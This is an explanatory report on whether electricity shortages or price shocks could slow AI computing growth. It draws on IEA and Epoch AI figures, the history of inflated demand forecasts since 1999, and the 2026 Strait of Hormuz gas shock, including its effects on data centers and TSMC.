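# Could energy shortages or price shocks slow the growth of AI computing?

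## What would it mean for energy to limit AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialized chips in data centers, large buildings full of computers that draw electricity day and night. Data centers of every kind used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and those that mainly serve AI used about a third of that, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Some people in the industry think energy, rather than chips or software, may come to set the rate of AI progress. Others think electricity costs too little, compared with the hardware, to hold back anyone who can afford the hardware. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, partly supports both views. It reports that AI companies have run into a bottleneck at the grid connection, but that US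 supply will probably keep up because operators who can pay for chips can most likely pay for power.

The two camps are often talking about different things, since "energy limits AI" has at least three meanings.

### Power, energy and the route to a trained model

Power is the rate of electricity use at a given moment, measured in watts, and energy is the total used over a period, measured in watt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* equates the power use of a 1 GW site with that of about a million US homes. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW running all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). A country's fuel use depends on energy over the year, but a grid has to meet demand in every hour, so a region with plenty of electricity in April can run short on a hot August afternoon.

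A power plant turns fuel, wind or sunlight into electricity, and high-voltage lines carry it to a substation near the data center, where transformers lower the voltage. Some developers instead build a power plant at the site. Engineers distinguish IT power, which the computing hardware needs, from facility power, which also covers cooling and other services. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that at peak load the whole facility needs about 1.2 times the IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere. AI chips use only part of the IT power, because the servers' other parts and the network between servers also need electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the chips' share of a site's total power at about 40%.

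The chips supply compute, the quantity of calculation available to train and run models. Ostrovsky writes that training a leading language model recently took around 10^26 calculations on hundreds of thousands of chips. Training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used about 0.31 TWh of electricity, or 35 MW for a year. That is 0.2% of the electricity AI used in 2025. Companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run, and still more to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Our World in Data thinks inference probably accounts for most of the total.

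AI companies do not publish a breakdown of their electricity use, so outsiders cannot say with any confidence which activities a company would cut first if it ran short of power. Ritchie calculates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that ten billion chatbot queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of the consumption of AI-focused data centers. Video generation, AI summaries in search results, advertising and content moderation may make up much of the rest.

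### Binding constraints

An input is a binding constraint at a given moment when it is so scarce that adding more of any other input would not help. If a company owns 100,000 chips but has electricity for only 60,000, buying another 50,000 chips would not increase its compute, because power is the binding constraint. If a new substation then supplies enough electricity for 200,000 chips, the number of chips becomes the binding constraint.

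The claim under test is that extra electricity would produce more AI progress now or soon, and that extra chips, money or better software would produce little without it. This is narrower than saying that AI needs a lot of electricity or that power is hard to get. It is hard to establish from complaints about shortages, because AI developers complain of many shortages. In April 2026 analysts at the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, described simultaneous competition for electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, which the agency expects to last at least through the end of 2027. Shortages may also differ between projects, with one waiting for a transformer while another,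 in a different state, has power but no chips.

### Three forms of the claim

The broadest version of the claim is that the world, or a large country, will have too little fuel or generating capacity in total. Grids in many regions would then lose their reserve margins (the generating capacity they hold above expected peak demand) at about the same time. Moving a data center elsewhere would not help, and AI could grow only if other users cut back.

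World figures give this version little support so far, though a national shortfall is easier to imagine than a global one. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts a 3.6% rise in world consumption in 2026. World generation is about 31,800 TWh, so that is an increase of roughly 1,100 TWh, about seven times what AI-focused data centers used in 2025. Ritchie, using the IEA's projections, attributes about 9% of the growth in world demand over the next five years to data centers. In the United States the share could be as high as half, because most of the new data centers are being built there and other American demand is growing slowly.

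A second possibility is that there is enough electricity overall but too little where and when data centers need it. Data centers are concentrated in a few places. They use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and over a quarter of Virginia's, according to Our World in Data, and nearly half of US data center capacity is in five regional clusters. Ritchie notes that the world's kettles or washing machines would also strain the grid if a handful of places had to power them all. Timing matters too. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that existing US grids could accommodate 76 GW of new demand if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, or about 22 hours' worth, by partly shutting down at peak times.

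A local shortage would produce different evidence from a general one. Projects would wait years for a connection in some areas while other areas had electricity to spare. Finished buildings would have no power, or chips would sit in storage. Developers would pay well above the usual price for power they could get sooner, and the IEA does find that slow grid connections are pushing US developers toward their own gas plants.

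Long lists of unbuilt projects are weaker evidence that energy is limiting AI than they appear. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned power. Only about a quarter of the proposed data centers would then reach their planned power. The IEA notes that developers also tend to request larger grid connections than they need at first. A queue for grid connections therefore includes both real unmet demand and projects that would have failed anyway.

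Finally, energy can limit AI through its price, when a buyer can get electricity at any time but finds it too expensive to be worth using. There would probably be few queues, but companies would cancel projects because of the expected bill, switch off older chips that do less work per watt, and build in countries with cheaper power. The cause might be a price shock, which is a sudden, large rise in the price of fuel or electricity that is still available. This happened in 2026, when war in the Middle East disrupted gas markets and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions. The IEA still expected world electricity demand to grow faster than in 2025, partly because of data centers. That forecast is at most weak evidence that the shock did not slow AI, since it covers all electricity users and we can infer little from it about what AI companies would have built at lower prices.

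In practice the forms overlap, because scarcity tends to raise prices. The clearest test is whether a buyer can get power immediately by paying more. If price is the obstacle, a richer buyer can, while one that can't afford the price goes without. In a local shortage, even the richest buyer must first pay for a power line, a transformer or a turbine and wait for it. This report uses "energy shortage" only for cases in which a buyer cannot get the electricity it wants, when and where it wants it, even at a high price.

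### How much electricity AI uses now

Analysts measure AI's demand in two ways, by the power its equipment could draw and by the energy it actually consumes.

On the first measure, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. Epoch multiplied the number of chips of each type by the chip's maximum rated power, then multiplied the sum by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building. For comparison, peak demand is about 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands. By mid-2026 Ostrovsky gave the worldwide figure only as "tens of gigawatts", with a large share of it in the United States. AI companies now also state their compute in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records OpenAI's disclosure that it used 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later.

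The record for the IT power of a single AI data center has also grown quickly, doubling about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. In August 2024 the largest was a Google site with 237 MW. In November 2026 it was an Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, with about 1,037 MW, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. The record would then have slightly more than doubled in nineteen months, which is slower than the recent trend. However, the list of future sites includes only projects already under construction, and developers can go from empty land to a working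 site in under two years. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled faster, every seven months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, in part because newer chips do more work per watt.

Figures for energy come mostly from the IEA. The average power in the table below is simply the energy divided by 8.76.

| | 2025 | 2030 (IEA central projection) |
|---|---|---|
| All data centers, energy | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
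| All data centers, average power | 55 GW | 108 GW |
| All data centers, share of world electricity | 1.5% | 3% |
| AI-focused data centers, energy | 155 TWh | 465 TWh |
| AI-focused data centers, average power | 18 GW | 53 GW |
| AI-focused data centers, share of world electricity | 0.5% | about 1.5% |

Our World in Data estimates that data centers used about 5% of US electricity in 2025, and that AI-focused ones probably used about 2%. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity consumption worldwide rose 17% that year for all data centers and 50% for AI-focused ones, while total electricity consumption rose 3%. Other estimates of data center consumption are higher. S&P Global's is 788 TWh for 2025, but almost two-thirds of the difference is due to its including cryptocurrency mining.

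The 12 GW gap between the 30 GW of capacity and the 18 GW of average use does not show that 12 GW of AI chips lacked electricity. The 30 GW figure is for the last weeks of 2025, and the stock of chips was smaller in every earlier month. If it had doubled smoothly from 15 GW over the year, its average would have been about 22 GW. Rated power is also a maximum that chips reach only when fully busy, and some chips had been delivered but not yet installed, for whatever reason. The multiplier of 2.5 is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes a data center's total draw as roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which would reduce the 30 GW to 24. The IEA and Epoch AI also count different things, since some AI chips run in data centers that the IEA does not class as AI-focused.

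Forecasts for 2030 differ far more than estimates of current use, and past forecasts of computing's electricity use have a poor record. Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centers alone could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. Drawing that much power all year would use 876 TWh, almost as much as the IEA projects for all data centers worldwide. Even half that would be close to the 465 TWh the IEA projects for AI worldwide. The IEA's figure implies that AI's electricity use will grow about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. Our World in Data notes that some critics consider the IEA among the most conservative forecasters of AI demand.

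Part of the explanation is that the IEA's 950 TWh forecast for 2030 already allows for delays in building and supplying data centers. Companies might well use more if electricity and chips were easier to get. The IEA's four scenarios range from very fast adoption of AI to weak demand, yet the highest and lowest fall within about 100 TWh of the central case. Ritchie explains that much of the supply is already "locked in", because data centers take years to build and chips, equipment and new power are all scarce in the near term. The IEA likewise says that bottlenecks have made its faster scenarios less likely, despite booming investment.

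## Were earlier warnings about computing and energy right?

People have predicted before that computers would overwhelm the power supply. The best-known case is "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", which Peter Huber and Mark Mills published in Forbes on May 31, 1999. They estimated that the Internet already used 8% of US electricity, and that unconnected computers and chip manufacturing brought the total to about 13%. They thought half of the grid would serve the digital economy within a decade. Other writers, worried about oil, argued that technological progress in general would stall as cheap energy ran out. Neither prediction has come true so far, but the reasons differ, and not all of them apply to AI.

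### "Dig more coal"

Huber and Mills built their estimate from the number of machines and the power each one drew. In their article, reprinted in Mills and Lovins's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), they assumed that a typical PC and its accessories needed about 1,000 watts. They said that the average user's 12 hours online a week implied about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Twelve hours a week at 1,000 watts is 624 kilowatt-hours a year, though they believed that business use was higher. They also assumed two or three more devices in the network for every device on a desk. With at least 100 million connected machines each using hundreds to thousands of kilowatt-hours, their total came to 290 TWh a year.

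Huber and Mills offered no calculation for the jump from 13% of US electricity to half, as Brian Hayes pointed out in American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* (2001). Even if every other use of electricity had stayed level, total US consumption would have had to grow by 5.7% a year for ten years. Huber and Mills put the growth rate at about 3%.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had studied office equipment for years, checked the inputs to the estimate of the Internet's electricity use against measurements. Their December 1999 memo, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'*, cut the estimate by about a factor of eight. Jonathan Koomey, who led the work, summarized a fuller survey in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000).

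| | Huber and Mills | Berkeley Lab |
|---|---|---|
| PC with monitor | 1,000 W | 150–200 W |
| Server | 1,500 W | 300 W |
| Mainframe computer | 250 kW | 10–20 kW |
| Internet, share of US electricity | 8% | about 1% |
| All digital equipment, including its manufacture | 13% | about 3% |

Mills defended the numbers before a committee of Congress in February 2000. He argued mainly that official surveys counted PCs separately but grouped routers, servers and telecommunications equipment under "other". This was a fair complaint, but Koomey replied that almost two-thirds of "other" was an accounting correction unrelated to computers. Hayes found that the 1,000 watts for a PC included about 800 for network devices that Mills never identified. He also used a borrowed power meter to test the computer equipment in his home office. The labels added up to 2,400 watts, but the equipment typically drew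 150 to 170 watts while he worked.

National electricity sales also counted against Mills. Retail sales grew 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995, and then only 2.1% a year as Internet use took off. This is weak evidence by itself, because growth in other uses might have slowed for unrelated reasons, but it is hard to reconcile with a new load that was supposedly on its way to using half the grid's electricity.

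When the deadline passed in 2009, computing used nowhere near half of all electricity. Koomey later estimated that data centers used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, and their share was 1.9% in 2018, according to Lovins (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Huber and Mills had the whole digital economy in mind, so a fairer comparison would also include PCs, phones and networks. Koomey's *New report out today* (2026) puts all computing at about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024.

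Amory Lovins, a longtime advocate of efficiency and renewable energy who argued with Mills by email in 1999, thinks such forecasts did damage. Between 1997 and 2003, he writes, power companies ordered more than 225 GW of new US generating capacity because they wrongly expected urgent demand, partly from information technology. Most of that capacity proved unnecessary. Investors had put in more than $100 billion, and demand took a decade or two to catch up with the supply.

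The Forbes article probably deserves little of the blame. The companies began ordering two years before it appeared, and they mostly built gas plants, while Huber and Mills were calling for coal. The harm came from a broader slowdown in electricity demand. Growth in electricity use fell from 2.4% a year in the 1990s to 0.8% in the 2000s and 0.2% in the 2010s, according to figures presented at a 2026 conference of NASEO, the association of US state energy officials.

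### Peak oil and technological progress

Peak oil is the idea that world oil production will reach a maximum and then decline for good, because companies extract the cheapest and best deposits first. The physicist Richard Jones made a more general version of this argument, without calling it peak oil, against people who expected computers to bring about a "Singularity" of extremely rapid progress. In *Our faith in technology*, an essay from about 2008, Jones pointed out that British energy use per person had risen from 20 gigajoules a year in 1800 to 175, mostly from fossil fuels. Making ten tonnes of steel took the energy in more than eight tonnes of oil. Google chose data center sites for their cheap, reliable power, as aluminum companies do for their smelters.

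Jones argued that Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, describes a plan that many companies carry out together rather than a law of nature. The companies need a stable society to do this, so chip progress would end if a shortage of resources or runaway climate change brought society down. He did not predict that society would collapse or give a date for it.

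Brian Wang, a technology blogger, replied in the comments that countries could manage an oil shortage by moving to nuclear power, renewables and biofuels, with some difficulty but without collapse. He also accused Jones of a double standard for criticizing people who extrapolate computing trends while accepting simplified fears about oil, without examining how fast fields decline or how extraction methods improve. Wang's reply challenges the suggestion that we should expect a collapse, but it does not refute Jones's conditional claim, since a collapsed society would stop making better chips.

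A more confident warning appeared in 2022 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good. *The great energy descent (short version)* gives a probability above 85% that the world will have less energy available in the coming decades. It predicts that oil production will decline before 2040 and says that anything is unlikely to replace it fast enough. Solar panels, wind turbines and reactors need metals, which take more energy to mine as ores get poorer. A new mine takes 7 to 15 years to go from exploration to production. The trucks, ships and planes that carry the parts run almost entirely on oil. The post says the decline in energy could prevent advanced AI altogether, and describes this as a possible benefit because it might lower the risk of human extinction.

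The main disagreement is over how companies and investors would respond to high energy prices. David Denkenberger, who co-founded a group that plans for food supply in disasters, told the author that companies would scale up any alternative already on the market because the rewards would be enormous. The author replied that prices can't rise without limit, since recessions tend to follow when energy costs reach about 10% of GDP, and that investors would then stop paying for mines and reactors. So far, the evidence on electricity supports Denkenberger's view. Jones had thought solar power was too expensive and too hard to mass-produce, but by Lovins's figures the world added between 585 and 730 GW of renewable capacity in 2024.

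By 2025 people were asking whether a decline in oil could delay or end the development of AI. The standard reply is that oil is a transport fuel and generates very little electricity. In 1999, Huber and Mills already attributed 96% of US generation to coal, nuclear, hydropower and gas. A fall in oil output would therefore not shut down a working data center.

An oil shortage could make new data centers harder to build. Mining companies burn diesel to dig up copper, ships and trucks move transformers and servers, and construction crews need fuel for their machines. To judge how much this matters, we would need to know how much oil goes into a data center and its power supply, and how easily builders could substitute for it. A gradual decline in oil supply would probably raise construction costs, which AI companies can bear better than most competing buyers of diesel. A breakdown of world trade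 would be far worse, but it would also cut off chips, so electricity might no longer be what limits AI computing.

### Is the forecast demand real this time?

Lovins thinks the power industry is repeating the mistake of the 1990s. He cites a review by RMI, the research group where he worked, which found that US utility planners' ten-year forecasts from 2006 to 2023 were 17% too high on average. He also expects efficiency to keep improving very quickly, as it did between 2010 and 2018, when the computing delivered by data centers worldwide grew by 550% but their electricity use grew by only 6%. Koomey and co-authors likewise warned regulators in March 2026 about a decades-old tendency to overestimate the energy use of information technology, and about developers who may submit duplicate requests for grid connections.

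The requests do look absurdly large. By September 2026, US grid operators and utilities had requests from data centers for over 700 GW, ten times what data centers were then using, and 474 GW of that was in Texas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests and no idea how many are real*). When the utility AEP Ohio imposed stricter terms to test how serious its applicants were, requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026, *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact on the grid*). *Powering AI*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, gives a larger drop, to 5.64 GW.

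Utilities discount the requests before planning for them, but perhaps not enough. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) reports that utilities forecast 166 GW of growth in US peak demand by 2030, with about 55% of it, or roughly 90 GW, coming from data centers. The NASEO presentation compares this data center figure with other benchmarks of 60 to 65 GW, one of them based on chip shipments.

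A forecast can exaggerate growth that is real. Since 2018, efficiency gains have not kept pace with the growth of computing. Researchers at Berkeley Lab, where Koomey worked when he rebutted Mills, now report rapid growth in data centers' electricity use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, June 2026) estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, compared with estimates of 60 to 80 TWh for about 2017. Like Huber and Mills, the researchers multiply the number of machines by the power each one draws, but they use shipment data and account for how busy the servers are. They also revised their earlier estimates slightly downward when new data showed fewer chips, so the method's errors are not all in the same direction.

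Data center growth has begun to affect national electricity use. US consumption rose by more than 4% between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and mid-2026, which was more than it had risen in the preceding 15 years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Data centers did not cause all of this increase. Lovins wrote in May 2025 that their contribution was barely distinguishable from noise, but his figures show that they used 29 TWh more in 2024 than in 2023, over a third of the 80 TWh weather-adjusted rise in national consumption.

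Koomey's objection that growth in electricity demand is local has held up better. In an August 2026 talk, described in *MIT processor database just released*, he showed that AEP Ohio's was the only one of four Ohio utility areas where demand had grown significantly in recent years. Demand was rising in parts of Virginia, Texas, Georgia and California, but not in many other states. This pattern makes a general US shortage less likely, but it is what we would expect if data centers were running into local shortages.

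The dispute is therefore mainly about the next few years. Smith and colleagues project that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh. The IEA's 2025 projection was only about 430 TWh. Other analysts have also raised their projections. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, recently raised its 2030 estimate by 55–65% relative to 2024, according to Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy and Emissions* (2026). After the experience of 1999, agreement among forecasters is weak evidence that they are right, particularly if they rely on the same chip forecasts. One supplier of Berkeley Lab's data has cut its forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, although each chip will be more powerful. Smith and colleagues also assume that every custom AI chip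 in the shipment data goes to the United States, because nobody has figures for how many go elsewhere.

Smith and colleagues do not model changes in the availability of grid power. They project roughly what the expected chips would consume if they could all be plugged in. If actual use in 2030 turns out much lower, the reason might be weak demand for AI or a lack of available electricity, so we could not determine from consumption figures alone whether energy had limited AI.

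McKinsey considers a shortfall more likely than an overbuild, even though it finds that grid requests are nine times its forecast of new demand by 2030, and that contracted and high-confidence projects alone are twice the forecast. It estimates that the United States has about 40 GW of spare capacity that operators can call on and another 100 GW that companies have committed to build, but that owners will probably retire 50 to 75 GW of old plants by 2030. That would leave 65 to 90 GW to meet about 120 GW of new demand, a shortfall of 30 to 55 GW. If demand grew by only 65 GW, there would be no shortfall.

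McKinsey also argues that surplus power plants would not go to waste, unlike the unused optical fiber of the early 2000s, because homes and factories could use the electricity. That is true, but whoever pays for the plants could still lose money while waiting for enough demand. The gas plants of that period could also serve any customer, and Lovins says their owners waited a decade or more for demand to grow enough.

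Overestimating electricity demand would also affect AI very differently from underestimating it. In the early 1970s, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest assumed that demand would keep growing 7% a year, and a public power company in Washington State started building five nuclear plants. The energy shocks of the mid-1970s ended that growth trend. The company finished only one plant and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A similar mistake today would hurt investors and electricity customers but leave AI companies with plenty of power. If planners instead wrongly dismissed the forecasts, the shortage would last for years, because a large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, and the average overhead transmission line takes more than ten.

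## Could a jump in energy prices stop the growth of computing?

How much a price shock could slow AI depends on electricity's share of the total cost of computing, which is small. The 2026 war that closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping tested whether that share is small enough for computing to keep growing through a price shock.

### Electricity's share of the cost

Suppose it costs C dollars a year to provide some amount of compute, including E dollars for electricity. If the price of electricity rises by a fraction r and the data center uses as much as before, the bill goes up by r × E. As a fraction of the total cost, the increase is r × E/C, and E/C is the electricity cost share. So:

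*percentage rise in the cost of compute = electricity cost share × percentage rise in the electricity price*

The formula leaves out anything else the shock might change. An owner who responds by using less electricity will pay slightly less than the formula's estimate, and one who also faces higher prices for chips or loans will pay more.

According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at US prices and rents for roughly $2 an hour, or over $15,000 a year. If we take the rent as $15,000, electricity makes up 6.7% of it. A 70% rise in the electricity price, about as much as gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by April 2026, would add 4.7% to the cost. Electricity would have to become 2.5 times as expensive to add 10%, and four times as expensive to add 20%.

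Newer chips use more power, but they also rent for more. Nvidia rates its Blackwell Ultra chip, on sale in 2026, at up to 1,400 watts, twice as much as the H100. With the same overheads and electricity price, it would use about $2,000 of electricity a year. If it rents for twice as much as an H100, electricity is still 6.7% of the rent. If it rents for three times as much, the share falls to 4.4%, and a 70% rise in electricity prices would add only 3.1% of the rent to costs. The newer chip would be more exposed to electricity prices than the H100 only if it rented for less than twice as much. That is unlikely while both are on the market, because the newer chip does more than twice as many calculations per second.

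All these figures are shares of the rent. Electricity is a larger share of the owner's costs whenever the rent includes a profit. If the owner of an H100 keeps 20% of the $15,000 rent as profit, the costs are $12,000. Electricity is 8.3% of that, and a 70% rise in its price adds 5.8% to the costs. The difference between electricity's share of the rent and its share of the costs grows when chips are scarce, because rents rise while the cost of running a chip stays the same.

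The owner's costs include Nvidia's profit. In an example from Epoch AI, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and keeps $30,000 of that as gross profit. If electricity prices quadrupled, an H100's owner would pay an extra $3,000 a year, or $12,000 over four years. Nvidia could cut its price by that much and still make a gross profit of $18,000 per chip. It has little reason to do so while customers are competing for its chips, but if expensive electricity deterred many of them, a lower chip price could keep much of the planned computing capacity affordable.

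### Why a running data center is harder to stop

A much smaller rise in electricity prices would stop a planned data center than would shut down a working one. Suppose an H100 earns $15,000 a year and costs $13,500: $1,000 for electricity, $2,000 for staff and maintenance, and $10,500 for the chip and its share of the building. (The $15,000 and the $1,000 come from Epoch AI; the other numbers are illustrative.) A developer who has not yet bought anything would expect a profit of $1,500 a year. That profit would disappear if electricity became 2.5 times as expensive, and investors would probably pull out at a smaller increase, since they want some return for their risk.

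Once the developer has bought the chip, switching it off would not recover the $10,500, so the chip is worth running as long as the rent covers electricity, staff and maintenance. In this example, the developer could pay up to $13,000 for electricity, 13 times the original price. The limit is lower for older chips, because their rents fall as better chips arrive.

The effect also depends on how long prices stay high. If the price quadrupled for only one year out of five, the extra $3,000 would average $600 a year, or about 4% of the rent. A developer deciding whether to build therefore cares more about the average electricity price expected over the life of the equipment than about today's price.

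Bitcoin mining shows what happens when electricity is the main cost. Miners run specialized computers that compete for newly issued coins. The network issues coins at a nearly fixed rate no matter how many computers compete, so new miners keep joining until the reward barely covers their costs. If electricity makes up 70% of a miner's costs, a 70% rise in electricity prices raises total costs by 49%, and miners with expensive power soon have to switch off. In December 2022 Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, filed for bankruptcy after energy prices rose and the price of bitcoin fell. It later leased much of its power capacity to CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, which could pay more for the same electricity.

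### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and most ships stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The main risk to electricity came from the loss of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. Almost 20% of the world's LNG had passed through the strait. An April ceasefire and an interim agreement in June raised hopes that the strait would reopen, and the IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026) assumed that it would fully reopen in the third quarter.

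*Why LNG is Falling Harder Than Oil in Hormuz* (Sassi, 2026) describes a 92% drop in LNG traffic through the Strait of Hormuz between late 2025 and mid-2026, with no LNG ships recorded in late August. Qatar then extended its cancellations of LNG deliveries into November, according to *Qatar extends LNG cancellations as Hormuz disruption drags on* (Euronews, 2026). By October a few tankers were leaving the Gulf, and *Gas Outlook Monthly* (Gas Outlook, 2026) called the market "tight, but non-catastrophic".

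The table shows how gas prices changed, based on the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), a monthly forecast from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Prices are in dollars per million British thermal units (MMBtu). The last column shows only the fuel cost, for a power plant that turns half of the gas's energy into electricity.

| | Earlier price | Later price | Fuel for 1 kWh of electricity |
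|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | $11.27 (February 2026) | $28.51 (October 2026) | 7.7 cents, rising to 19.5 |
| East Asia | $10.82 (February 2026) | $28.59 (October 2026) | 7.4 cents, rising to 19.5 |
| United States | $3.53 (2025 average) | $3.37 (forecast 2026 average) | 2.4 cents, falling to 2.3 |

Prices in Europe and Asia had thus risen by over 150%, more than twice the increase Epoch AI was considering in April. They were also volatile. The main European gas price settled at €103.94 per megawatt-hour on October 30, its highest since December 2022, then fell to €84 within days (Kennedy, *TTF forensics*, 2026). It was back at €96 on November 23, when forecasters expected a cold spell and Europe's gas stores were only 69% full (The News International, *European natural gas prices surge 8.6%*, 2026).

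If electricity had risen by the same percentage as gas, the cost of running an H100 would have gone up by about 10% in Europe and 11% in East Asia. This is probably an overestimate, because wind, nuclear and coal plants do not burn gas, and grid charges make up part of most electricity bills. But the most expensive plant needed to meet demand usually sets the wholesale price, so when that is a gas plant, the higher fuel cost raises the price of all the electricity sold in that hour.

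Prices might have risen much further if other producers had not made up most of the LNG lost from the Gulf. An executive at the trading company Vitol told a conference in December that the loss was about 20% of the world's LNG, according to gCaptain's *Iran War to Create Lasting Risk Premium for LNG Flow, Vitol Says* (2026). The IEA found that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) shipped 35 billion cubic meters less between March and June than a year earlier, but that producers elsewhere supplied 27 billion more. World production fell by only 4%. The agency later forecast a 3% fall for 2026 as a whole if the strait remained largely closed, according to EconoTimes' *IEA Forecasts 3% LNG Supply Drop as Gulf Disruption Delays Relief* (2026).

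Gas is a large part of costs for most of the users who gave it up. Fertilizer makers use gas as a raw material as well as a fuel. Factories in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan produced less, and the Norwegian company Yara said it cut production in the third quarter because of high gas prices, according to EconoTimes' *European Gas Futures Top €100/MWh as Winter Supply Risks Grow* (2026). Some Asian power companies switched from gas to coal. These cutbacks left more gas for buyers who could afford higher prices, including the power companies that supply chip factories.

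### Why American gas stayed cheap

The United States produces more gas than it uses and is the world's largest exporter of LNG. Its export terminals were already running at full capacity before the war, so European and Asian buyers could not get much more American gas by offering higher prices, and the US price hardly moved.

The entrepreneur Tony Pan argued instead, in *What war in the Middle East means for AI*, an opinion article for the World Economic Forum, that the worldwide squeeze would also tighten the American gas market and raise the cost of AI there. Export terminals did open or expand during 2026, and the EIA expects exports to average 17.6 billion cubic feet a day for the year, 2.5 billion more than in 2025. But it expects production to rise by 5.4 billion, over twice as much. In January, before the war, the EIA's Iraola reported a price forecast of just under $3.50 for 2026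 and $4.60 for 2027. By November the agency had cut these to $3.37 and $2.88.

This protected the country with the most AI data centers, but it also means the war is not evidence of what a gas shock inside the United States would do. The fuel costs in the table allow a rough estimate. If a whole data center draws twice its chips' rated power, each 700-watt H100 accounts for around 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If American gas had cost as much as European gas did in October, and gas plants had set the price in every hour, electricity would have cost about 17 cents more per kilowatt-hour. That adds about $2,100 a year, or 14% of the H100's rent. If investors expected an increase like this to last, it could stop projects with thin profit margins, but it would be far too small to make owners switch off working chips.

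### Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea

Even if American data centers have cheap power, they still depend on chips from East Asia. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory they use. Epoch AI says that Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each get 30–40% of their electricity from gas, but Pan puts Taiwan's share at about 50%. Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025.

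TSMC uses a lot of electricity, but its revenue is so high that the bill hardly matters. Epoch AI calculates that the company used 25 TWh in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At Taiwan's average industrial price of NT$3.81 per kilowatt-hour, that would have cost $3 billion. Epoch describes this as under 3% of revenue, but it is closer to 3.3%, since TSMC's revenue that year was about $90 billion.

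Electricity's share of TSMC's revenue has since fallen. TSMC used about 28.76 TWh in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *TSMC’s renewable energy gap is putting Taiwan’s AI chip advantage at risk*. If its use grew by another 15% in 2026, it would need 33 TWh, costing $3.9 billion at the same price. TSMC's revenue was $122.8 billion in the first three quarters, and its fourth-quarter forecast implies about $176 billion for the year. Electricity would then come to 2.2% of revenue, or 4.5% if the price doubled. TSMC's operating profit was 60% of revenue in the second quarter, so electricity would have to cost more than 25 times as much to eliminate that profit.

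An LNG shortage would be more dangerous for TSMC than a high price. Taiwan has no gas pipeline from abroad, and Pan writes that it keeps less than two weeks of LNG in strategic reserve. If enough tankers failed to arrive, the government might have to ration electricity. Epoch AI expects that Taiwan and South Korea would cut off electricity to other businesses before chip factories, and notes that the US government would have strong reasons to help Taiwan get LNG. Taiwan's government said in the spring that a "major" LNG-producing country, which it did not name, had promised to meet its needs.

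TSMC's statements suggest the problem was manageable. In April, its chief financial officer said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the government had secured enough LNG through at least May and that the company expected no near-term disruption. He warned that some chemicals and gases would probably become more expensive. Three months later, the prepared remarks on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) did not mention energy supply. The company raised its investment budget for the year from at most $56 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans.

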